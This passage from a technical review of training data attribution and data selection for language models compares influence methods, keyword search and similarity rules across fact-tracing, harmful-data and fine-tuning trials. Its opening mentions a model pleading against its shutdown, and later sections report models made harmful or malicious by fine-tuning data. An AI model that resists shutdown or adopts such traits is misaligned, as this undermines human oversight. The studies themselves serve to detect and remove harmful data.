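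Reading the passages can't establish that they caused the response. Many survival stories in the corpus would look like good explanations for a plea against shutdown, including any with scores near zero, which someone who reads only the top ten never sees. Comparisons offer some protection against this mistake. Grosse and colleagues traced the same response in two models, and the smaller model's list showed that the method does not always return passages with a fitting theme. Ruis and colleagues' control questions served a similar purpose. Neither comparison measures how the model would have responded without training on the passages, so the lists are best treated as hypotheses about how a model generalises.

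### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Factual questions allow a stricter test of relevance, because a passage either states the fact or doesn't. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the paper that introduced TrackStar, used 5,415 facts, such as the country Carleton College is in. For each fact, it searched all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. A separate language model labeled each retrieved passage as supporting the fact or not, and about 12% of its labels were wrong in a manual check of 200 passages.

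The paper compared TrackStar with two search methods that ignore the trained model. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Gecko compares embeddings. The first measure, mean reciprocal rank, averages a score over all facts. A fact scores 1 if the top passage states it, 1/2 if the first passage that states it comes second, and so on. The last column of the table gives the results of the one-step test described earlier, averaged over the top ten passages.

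| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's prediction more. A smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences showed the same pattern. Even the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's top ten.

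The one-step test favours gradient methods because a product of gradients estimates the effect of one training step. It also starts from the finished model, which may have learned a common fact much earlier in training and so gain little from a passage that plainly states it. The test therefore shows that stating a fact is different from affecting a prediction, but it doesn't show that TrackStar found the passages the model originally learned from.

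For moderately common facts, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names in it. Some of the passages that didn't state the fact still make sense. When the model correctly predicted that a man called Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor who shares his first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast listing about comics for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit. Passages that stated the fact ranked higher as models grew and trained for longer.

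A method's success can also depend on how many passages it searches. In the Wikipedia test, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each fact came with only 300 distracting sentences, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million.

Jiao and colleagues saw the same advantage for keyword search when they ran an older fact-tracing test alongside their DATE-LM benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, BM25 ranked 87% of the supporting examples, the ones that state the facts, in the top 50. Cosine similarity between gradients ranked 26% there, and LESS only 4%. They also removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model. Removing LESS's choices lowered accuracy more, even though LESS had found so few of the supporting examples. The model got 29% of the facts right without LESS's choices and 39% without BM25's.

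Methods can score well on the older test by matching shared words, so Jiao and colleagues built one in which word overlap helps less. They planted errors by swapping the answers in half of the training examples about 20 subjects, so that an Italian cheese, for example, came from Canada. The retrained model made similar errors on new questions, such as placing the death of Pietro Ferrero in Canada. Each method had to find the planted examples that led to these errors. Gradient cosine placed 63% of those examples in its top 50, the same as representation similarity and twice as many as BM25.

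Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining again separated methods that had looked equally good. Before removal, the 8-billion-parameter model consistently made all of the test errors. After retraining without the top ten examples per subject, the errors persisted in 1% of cases for gradient cosine, 20% for representation similarity, 23% for LESS and 27% for BM25. This is some of the best evidence that gradients can identify the examples behind a behaviour when text similarity cannot. However, the plain dot product of the same gradients did worst, at 33%.

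### Harmful examples in a fine-tuning pool

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a test in which gradient methods did very badly. They mixed 20 harmful examples, each a dangerous request with a compliant answer, into sets of 20, 60 or 230 ordinary ones. Fine-tuning on the largest mixture raised Llama-2-7B's rate of compliance with other harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%. For each harmful test case, they checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first.

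| Model | Harmful share of the data | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 7.5% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 10.0% | 96.0% |

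Random selection would succeed at a rate equal to the harmful share in each row, so the lowest results for Llama-2 are far worse than chance. Noise alone would not produce that, so the methods must have consistently ranked certain harmless examples above harmful ones. For a response about insider trading, DataInf ranked an answer about recycling paper first, and the other two gradient methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example about identity theft first.

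Representation similarity did less well further down the ranking. With Mistral and 8% harmful data, its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples, though the gradient methods did worse, at 10% to 11%. It was good at finding one harmful example, but removing its top 20 would have left most of the harmful examples in the dataset.

In one explanation, Li and colleagues argue that the Hessian of a LoRA fine-tuned model has such a low rank that damping makes its inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces the influence formula to a product of gradients. This fits the near-identical results for LiSSA and the gradient product and explains why curvature didn't help, but it doesn't explain why the gradient product failed. Another explanation is that the gradients may be unreliable because it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. During training, the gradient methods'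 accuracy was low and unstable, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

Their third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in the parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This argument is weak, because the influence formula also depends on the direction of the move. The two fine-tuned models ended up about 0.18 apart, as expected if they had moved at right angles (0.13 × √2 ≈ 0.18), so the two kinds of training did change the parameters differently.

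### Why DATE-LM gives a better result

Jiao and colleagues set a task that looks harder. They hid between 66 and 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, so less than 1% of the data was unsafe. They graded each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe examples that are flagged. The curve shows how both change as one moves down the ranking. The area is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one, and about 0.01 for a random order. The table gives averages over three sets of unsafe examples.

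| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.609 | not run | not run |
| DataInf | 0.563 | 0.552 | not run | not run |

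The gradient methods did far better than chance, but representation similarity easily outperformed them on the largest model, as Li and colleagues also found at this size. The two studies disagree on whether gradient methods work at all.

The scarcity of unsafe examples can't explain that disagreement, because they were rarer in DATE-LM. The size of the pool can't explain it either, because Li and colleagues had at most 250 examples to rank, which should have made the task easier.

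The method is a more likely cause. All the gradient methods in the 2024 test use unnormalised gradients, so a single example with a very large gradient can rank first for almost every target. In DATE-LM, the methods that scale gradients to equal length beat those that don't on every model. In the Wikipedia fact-tracing test, scaling also raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266.

The measure of success also matters. If one harmless outlier ranks first and 70 unsafe examples come directly after it, the method would score zero in a test of its top choice but about 0.94 on the area measure. Jiao and colleagues also averaged each example's scores over 10 to 30 unsafe targets, which reduces the effect of any one target's quirks, while Li and colleagues judged each target separately. The difference in measures explains only part of the gap, though. With Llama-2 and 8% harmful data, the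 gradient methods' top 20 contained only about 14% of the harmful examples, so these methods had little useful signal below the top either.

The choice of target text had the largest effect. For the main results, Jiao and colleagues used unsafe responses taken from the datasets. When they used the fine-tuned Pythia model's own unsafe responses instead, the area under the curve for the JailbreakBench examples, one of the three sets, fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 for every gradient method. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use these methods to explain a model's own output.

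Gradient methods also did worse on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the smaller ones, and Li and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models. On the JailbreakBench examples, the plain dot product scored 1.000 with Llama-3.2-1B and 0.274 with Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model was trained with a batch size of 1 instead of 4, so model size may not be the only cause.

Jiao and colleagues added about 100 safe refusals of dangerous requests to the data (last column of the table). Every attribution method wrongly ranked many of them as unsafe. The score for WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. In this setting, a classifier is the better tool for someone who only wants to remove unsafe text.

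A method that is good at finding unsafe examples may not find the ones that made the model unsafe. Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. On ToxicChat prompts, the retrained model gave severely unsafe answers 23% of the time when LESS chose the examples and 29% when representation similarity did, even though representation similarity had identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly. LESS also did better on the other two sets. But the measurement is noisy. A model trained on none of the unsafe examples gave such answers 32% of the time, more often than the model trained without only the 30 that LESS chose.

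*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* offers a broader reason why tests disagree. It compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found almost no correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings. A more lenient test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients. When they used different kinds, it passed 65% only for keyword search paired with embeddings. A list of the most influential examples therefore depends heavily on the method that produced it.

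### Removing a property from the corpus

The tests with harmful data assume that harmful examples are the right answer. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that checks this kind of assumption before grading the rankings. It has three steps:

1. Choose a property and remove every training sentence that has it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains, and keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
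3. For each of those items, see how many of the removed sentences appear among the ten most influential.

They applied it to four grammatical phenomena and to facts about the world, using models of the GPT-2 type trained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar items are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Each training sentence *z* gets the difference between its influence on the correct sentence, *s*<sup>+</sup>, and on the wrong one, *s*<sup>−</sup>:

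$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^{+}) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^{-})$$

The subtraction cancels whatever influence the two sentences share. A training sentence about boys and injuries should affect both about equally, while one that uses "himself" correctly should help the first more.

Removing the sentences usually lowered accuracy, as intended. For words such as "any" and "anymore", which need a negation or something similar, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was sentences that begin with "there are", which the larger models still handled well. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some of these sentences.

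Facts were harder to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and removing the supporting sentences made it lose only 261 of these. The rest could not be used in the test.

The table gives the share of the top ten that came from the removed sentences, for the best of K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient cosine.

| Property | Example | Best share of the top ten | Keyword search (BM25) |
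|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with quantifiers | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Worse |
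| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena and TrackStar on facts, while gradient cosine was consistently the weakest. The results for keyword search depend partly on the use of sentence pairs. When two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", the search comes down to one word, which happens to mark the grammatical property perfectly. A factual pair such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differs only in the country, so keyword search scores any sentence about France about as highly as one that mentions both Paris and France. Keyword search did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

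Many of the apparent misses were still loosely relevant. The sentence "the boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive pronoun, but its pronoun "his" agrees with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found such partial cues in most of the grammatical misses. In the Yale team's grammar study, described in the previous section, removing this kind of indirect evidence lowered the accuracy of retrained models, which suggests that it can matter.

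For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were common. Scaling all gradients to the same length stops long passages from dominating, but it probably also favours short ones, because a single name makes up most of a short sentence's gradient.

The low figures for facts may understate how well the methods worked. A sentence counted as a hit only if it contained both names, but the text whose removal erased the fact also included sentences with just one name, unless that name was very common. Some sentences counted as misses were therefore part of that text.

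The figures for grammar have a different problem. If neither model knew a rule and both guessed independently, a quarter of the sentence pairs would pass the check in step 2 by luck. This is a concern for word order in questions, where the largest model was right only 59% of the time even with the full corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues tried other definitions of "learned" and reached much the same conclusions. However, they trained only one model per setting and ranked a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

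The subtraction also needs a matched wrong sentence, which someone tracing a chatbot's reply rarely has. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for "there are" sentences, word order and facts, but not for reflexives or words that need a negation.

### Scoring examples against a concept

Several of these failures have a common source. The target is one particular text, with its own names, length and phrasing, while the person asking usually cares about a general behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the target text with a measure of the behaviour inside the model. They start from a direction **v** in the model's internal states that tracks a trait, such as malice or flattery. The strength of the trait on a text *x* is the dot product of **v** with the model's internal state *a*(*x*), and the score of a training example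 *z* becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathbf{v}}(z) = \nabla_\theta\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Apart from the sign, only the first factor differs from the usual formula, so the calculation takes just as long. Two rough approximations are much faster. The vector filter drops the gradients and scores each example by **v** · *a*(*z*), which is how strongly the example expresses the trait. Projection difference takes this score and subtracts the score of the response the model would have written itself, since training on an example that matches the model's existing behaviour changes the model little. For 1,000 examples, standard influence functions took 1,161 seconds, projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57.

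Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of half good and half bad data, removed the examples with the highest scores, and retrained. For every dataset and trait, removing examples scored against the concept reduced the bad behaviour more than removing examples scored by standard influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on the whole mixture.

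The direction **v** gives the method some advantage in this comparison, because it contains information about the trait that a single target text does not. This advantage is also the practical reason to use the method, since people who want to remove a trait can usually describe it in advance.

The fast approximations did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour under test, sometimes beating standard influence functions, but were unreliable when it did not. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to pick out the harmful examples in a set of school mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes. These problems don't look malicious, but training on them still made the model malicious. The gradient methods had an advantage here because they estimate both how training on an example changes the model and what the example resembles.

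Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by theme, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal states into features that people can often recognise. One prompt asked about revenge, and the model's violent answer mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws in passing. Standard influence functions traced the answer to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while concept scores traced it to conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression. Grouping examples makes people less likely to over-interpret a few of them, but someone still has to interpret the themes.

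In a more realistic trial, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations written by volunteers, a small share of them toxic. Training on all the conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The vector filter did best. When trained on the 5% of examples this filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, and 0.8 for malice. Because all the malice scores were so low, the trial is better evidence of how little data the model needed than of which method removes harm best.

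## Fine-tuning trials: does influence choose better data than cheaper rules?

In a fine-tuning trial, researchers score the examples in a large pool by their estimated influence on a small target set, fine-tune a model on the top few percent, and measure its performance on a benchmark. They compare it with models fine-tuned on the whole pool and on subsets of the same size chosen at random or by a similarity rule. In the published trials, influence usually beats random choice when the subset is small and chosen for a single task. On many benchmarks, the advantage is a few points at most. It tends to shrink as the subset grows, and it can disappear when the comparison is with a good similarity rule or takes into account the compute used for scoring.

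### How LESS chooses its data

Most of these trials include LESS, whose outline appeared in the first section. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, started from about 270,000 examples in four public instruction datasets and chose 5% of them for each target task. In detail, the procedure has five steps:

1. Warm the model up on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each.
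2. At each checkpoint, convert every pool example's gradient into the step that Adam, the optimiser, would take, and project it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Project the plain gradients of the target examples in the same way, and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
4. Take the cosine similarity between each pool example's step and each subtask's average gradient, multiply it by the epoch's average learning rate, and add up the results over the four checkpoints.
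5. Give each pool example its highest score on any subtask, and train on the top 5%.

For a pool example *z* and a target *t*, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LESS}}(z,t)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla L(t;\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big)$$

where *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model at checkpoint *i*, *η̄<sub>i</sub>* is the learning rate and *Γ* is the Adam step. The warm-up stands in for training on the chosen data, which can't happen until someone has chosen them.

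Adam roughly divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's usual size. In the two-parameter model from the first section, the pool example has a gradient of (2, 1) and the target (1, 1). If the usual sizes are 4 and 0.5, the Adam step is proportional to (0.5, 2), so the second parameter now moves more than the first. The step's cosine with the target gradient is 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the raw gradient.

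Using the cosine instead of the dot product corrects for response length. An example's gradient is the average over the tokens in its response, and this average tends to be smaller for long responses. The dot product therefore favours short responses, and Xia and colleagues found that selecting by dot product gave markedly worse data.

### The results from 2024

The table gives Xia and colleagues' 2024 results. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, TyDiQA has questions about passages in nine languages, and BBH tests reasoning. The scores for the 5% subsets are averages over three random seeds.

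| Model | Benchmark | Full pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
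| Mistral-7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It also beat training on the full pool in five of them, perhaps because the pool contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful for a given task. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points for LESS, so a lead such as 54.6 against 54.3 means little.

The rules that need less compute did poorly in this trial. With Llama-2-7B, keyword search (BM25) gained about a point over random choice on MMLU and BBH and nothing on TyDiQA. Choosing data by similarity between the model's internal (hidden) states did worse than random choice on all three. One case suggests that these rules matched the language rather than the task. For a Bengali question about a passage, both picked other Bengali texts, such as a hate-speech classification task, while LESS picked an English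 question about a passage.

Xia and colleagues also reported what each step took on a single A100 GPU.

| Step | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up training | 6 hours | – |
| Gradients for the pool | 48 hours | 17.7 GB |
| Scoring and choosing | Under 1 minute | – |

The storage figure matches keeping 8,192 two-byte numbers for each of the 270,000 examples at each of four checkpoints. Once the pool's gradients are stored, selecting data for a new target task takes little more than the final one-minute step.

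### A similarity rule that uses one forward pass

A year later, in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a different version of hidden-state similarity, called RDS+, came out ahead. Xia and colleagues had used only the last token's hidden state. RDS+ averages the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens and gives later tokens more weight. For three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A language model processes text from left to right, so later tokens' states can reflect more of it. RDS+ scores a pool example against a target example by the cosine similarity between the two examples' averages, which takes one forward pass per example and no warm-up.

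Ivison and colleagues also changed the selection rule for both LESS and RDS+. Their round-robin rule cycles through the target examples, each time adding the pool example that scores highest for that target to the subset. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained on 10,000 examples per task, chosen from a pool of 200,000. "Balanced" random choice draws equally from each source dataset.

| Benchmark | Balanced random | LESS | RDS+ |
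|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Codex (programming) | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

Most of the 2.2-point lead of RDS+ over LESS comes from Codex, where the gap is 12.2 points, or about 18 of the test's 148 problems. On the other six benchmarks, the two averages are about half a point apart. Ivison and colleagues repeated only the random selections, three times each, and ran the other methods once. The trial is weak evidence that RDS+ chooses better data than LESS, but it suggests that a rule that needs much less compute can perform about as well.

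The case for RDS+ is stronger on large pools. When Ivison and colleagues enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples and again chose 10,000, the average score for RDS+ rose to 50.5. Four of the other scoring methods got worse, apparently because a bigger pool contains more bad examples that happen to score well. They did not run LESS on the large pool because computing gradients three times for 5.8 million examples was beyond their budget, so the trial doesn't show how LESS would have done there.

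They then chose 326,000 examples to serve all seven tasks at once. RDS+ averaged 50.9, about the same as training on the entire pool (50.8) and better than a human-curated mixture of the same size (49.5). Plain random choice averaged 44.5, and balanced random choice averaged 47.5, so drawing equally on the sources added three points without any scoring. In a trial that compares a scoring method only with plain random choice, that improvement could look like an effect of the scores.

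Similarity rules have also kept improving. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reduces the dimension of the representations before comparing them. With 70,000 examples chosen from a pool of 2 million, its better variant beat RDS+ by 1.36 points and training on the full pool by 0.71. With 100,000 examples, the margins were 1.54 and 0.61.

### Counting the compute spent on scoring

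The comparisons so far give every method the same number of training examples but ignore the compute used to select them. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) counts both scoring and training against a single compute budget, measured in arithmetic operations. Yin and Rush fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the same four source datasets as Xia and colleagues.

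By their count, training Llama-2-7B takes 4.69×10¹⁰ operations per token, so training once on the whole pool of 95.7 million tokens takes about 4.5×10¹⁸. Scoring the pool takes 10⁸ operations with BM25, 4.4×10¹⁶ with a small embedding model, 1.5×10¹⁸ with perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts each example), and 8.3×10¹⁸ with LESS.

Suppose the compute budget is exactly one training pass over the pool. BM25 leaves almost all of it for training. Perplexity scoring uses a third, leaving enough to train on 66% of the pool. Computing LESS's scores alone would take 1.84 times the budget. A budget of 8.5×10¹⁸ would cover those scores and one pass over the top-scoring 5%, but the same compute would be enough for almost two passes over the whole pool.

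The balance changes when a 7-billion-parameter model scores the data for a larger one. The table gives the compute for scoring as a share of one training pass over the pool.

| Model to train | Operations for one pass | Embeddings | Perplexity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.5×10¹⁸ | 1% | 34% | 184% |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.4×10¹⁸ | 0.5% | 18% | 98% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.8×10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 3% | 17% |

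Yin and Rush estimated the figure for LESS by counting the operations in the warm-up and scaling that count up by the ratio of 48 hours to 6. A direct count of forward and backward passes at four checkpoints would be higher, so their estimate probably doesn't overstate the compute LESS needs.

The benchmark results followed the same pattern. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, BM25 and embeddings gave better scores than LESS for the same total compute. LESS and perplexity became worthwhile only for the 70-billion-parameter model, and only with more than 5% of the data. To find the turning point, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results:

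$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar P - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\, C(k)/C(|\mathcal{D}|)}\right)$$

*P*(*k*) is the benchmark score after choosing and training on *k* examples, *P*<sub>0</sub> is the score without fine-tuning, and *P̄* is the upper limit on the score. *C*(*k*) is the compute for scoring and training together, *C*(|𝒟|) is the compute for the full dataset, and *λ* describes how quickly the method's performance improves with compute. Extrapolating from the smaller models, they concluded that the trained model should be about 5 times as large as the scoring model when data is chosen by perplexity, and about 10 times as large when it is chosen by gradients. The 70-billion-parameter runs agree with the estimate for gradients, but they are the only runs at that ratio.

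The basic version of this model assumes that every method reaches the same ceiling after one pass over the data, so it doesn't allow a subset to beat the full pool, although the fitted curves allow some leeway. LESS's subsets beat the full pool in five of Xia and colleagues' nine comparisons. If a subset really is better than the whole pool, more training can't replace the benefit of scoring. At the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues quoted for an A100, LESS's 54 hours would cost $216, and many developers would pay that for a better model. The compute argument against scoring is strongest when the subset only matches the pool.

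Reusing the pool's gradients across several tasks also helps LESS. With Llama-2-7B on MMLU, LESS matched the best low-compute methods when 10 tasks shared the gradients and beat them at 20. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it matched them at 5 tasks and beat them at 10. Yin and Rush also found that LESS was consistently the best method when they counted only the training compute, so they object only to the compute it uses to choose the data.

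### Scoring the pool from losses alone

*Train on Validation (ToV)* tries to reduce that computation by using the fact that the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. A small training step on a target example therefore lowers the loss on a pool example by about as much as a step on the pool example lowers the loss on the target. So one can fine-tune briefly on the target set and see which pool examples' losses change most.

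The method trains a base model on 4,096 random pool examples. After each of four epochs, it trains a copy of the model on the target set for one epoch at a tenth of the learning rate, then compares the two models' losses on every remaining pool example. Each example's score is its average change in loss.

In five trials with Llama-3-8B, each repeated 10 times, the method chose 8,192 examples from a pool of 36,864. It beat LESS in four trials and lost slightly in the other, where the pool contained nothing from the target's own dataset. It also beat random choice, and sometimes the improvement was as large as that from doubling the number of training examples. The learning rate was tuned on random subsets, which favoured random choice.

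Two other features, both absent from LESS, may have contributed to these results. The method sorts the pool into 10 groups by length and takes equally many examples from each, because short examples have noisier scores. In the main trials, half of the final subset also came from the random examples used for the base model. The trials also measured loss on held-out target text rather than accuracy on a benchmark, and the target set had 1,024 examples, compared with the nine that LESS had for TyDiQA.

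Using forward losses alone takes only about a third less compute per pool example than LESS. Comparing two models after each of four epochs takes eight forward passes. LESS computes gradients at four checkpoints, which is equivalent to about 12 forward passes by Yin and Rush's rule that a gradient takes about as much compute as three. The gains in memory and simplicity are larger, because there are no per-example gradients to compute, compress or store.

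### Serving several skills at once

LESS was designed to improve one skill at a time, and it works less well when a single subset is meant to improve several. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* tested it with Llama-3-8B on seven benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. LESS averaged half a point more than random selection when the subset was 5% of the pool, but half a point less at 10% and 15%.

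The paper traces this to the scale of the scores. Some targets get much higher scores than others from the whole pool, so a rule that judges each example by its highest score favours those targets. MMLU had the highest average scores and the largest share of the chosen examples, yet LESS did no better on it than random choice. Answers on MMLU are very short, and for six of the seven benchmarks, shorter answers went with higher average scores (correlation −0.77). Across individual target examples the correlation was only −0.08, so length can't be the whole explanation. The bias persists even though LESS scales every gradient to the same magnitude.

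The proposed remedy, BIDS, starts with LESS's scores and normalises them for each target example by subtracting their mean over the pool and dividing by their standard deviation. It then builds the subset by repeatedly adding the example whose score on any one target most exceeds the subset's current average for that target.

Suppose scores for a multiple-choice target average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and scores for a coding target average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Example X scores 7 on multiple choice and 0.05 on coding, and example Y scores 5 and 0.08. LESS's rule prefers X, because 7 is more than 5. After normalisation, X scores 1 and 0, and Y scores 0 and 3, so BIDS picks Y. If a third example has normalised scores of 0 and 2.5, BIDS still picks X next, because the subset already averages 3 on coding but 0 on multiple choice.

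| Share of the pool | Random | LESS | Hidden-state similarity | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 41.8 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 46.1 |

BIDS has the best average at every size, and both of its changes contribute. But at 15%, its lead over random choice comes entirely from IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where BIDS scored 22.6 and random choice 18.8. On the other six benchmarks, random choice was slightly ahead. In the paper's most striking result, four epochs on BIDS's 15% beat one epoch on the full pool by 47.1 to 46.9, but without IFEval the full pool leads by 0.8 points. BIDS repairs a flaw in LESS's selection rule, but these figures don't show a broad advantage over training on the full pool.

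### The 2026 comparison with several seeds

These papers are hard to compare because each changes the score, the selection rule, the pool and the subset size together. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000, trained Llama-2-7B with three seeds for each setting, and compared the results with those from three random subsets of each size.

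When every method used round-robin selection, LESS's scores gave the best results on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. RDS+ did best on GSM8K, and random choice was competitive on Codex with larger subsets. Random choice generally trailed at 500 or 1,000 examples and caught up as the subsets grew. Across four newer models, LESS's scores still gave the best results on most benchmarks. But one of them, Qwen3 4B, did better on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning, a baseline that many earlier trials left out.

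The ranking changed when Nayak and colleagues switched the pool to Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection. RDS+ and ordinary embeddings then often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. LESS kept its lead on TyDiQA, where it had also led in Ivison and colleagues' trial. This is the only benchmark on which gradients have a consistent advantage, perhaps because a text's language can easily distort measures of similarity, as in the Bengali example.

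Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the subset closest to the target set can improve on a random one. The limit's main size-dependent term shrinks in proportion to *B*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, where *B* is the number of examples in the subset and *d* is the number of features per example. With LESS's 8,192 features, going from 500 to 10,000 examples shrinks this term by only 0.04%. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss. The limit is compatible with random choice catching up as the subset grows, but it doesn't explain why this happens so quickly, unless the features vary in far fewer than 8,192 dimensions.

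### Good subsets and accurate scores

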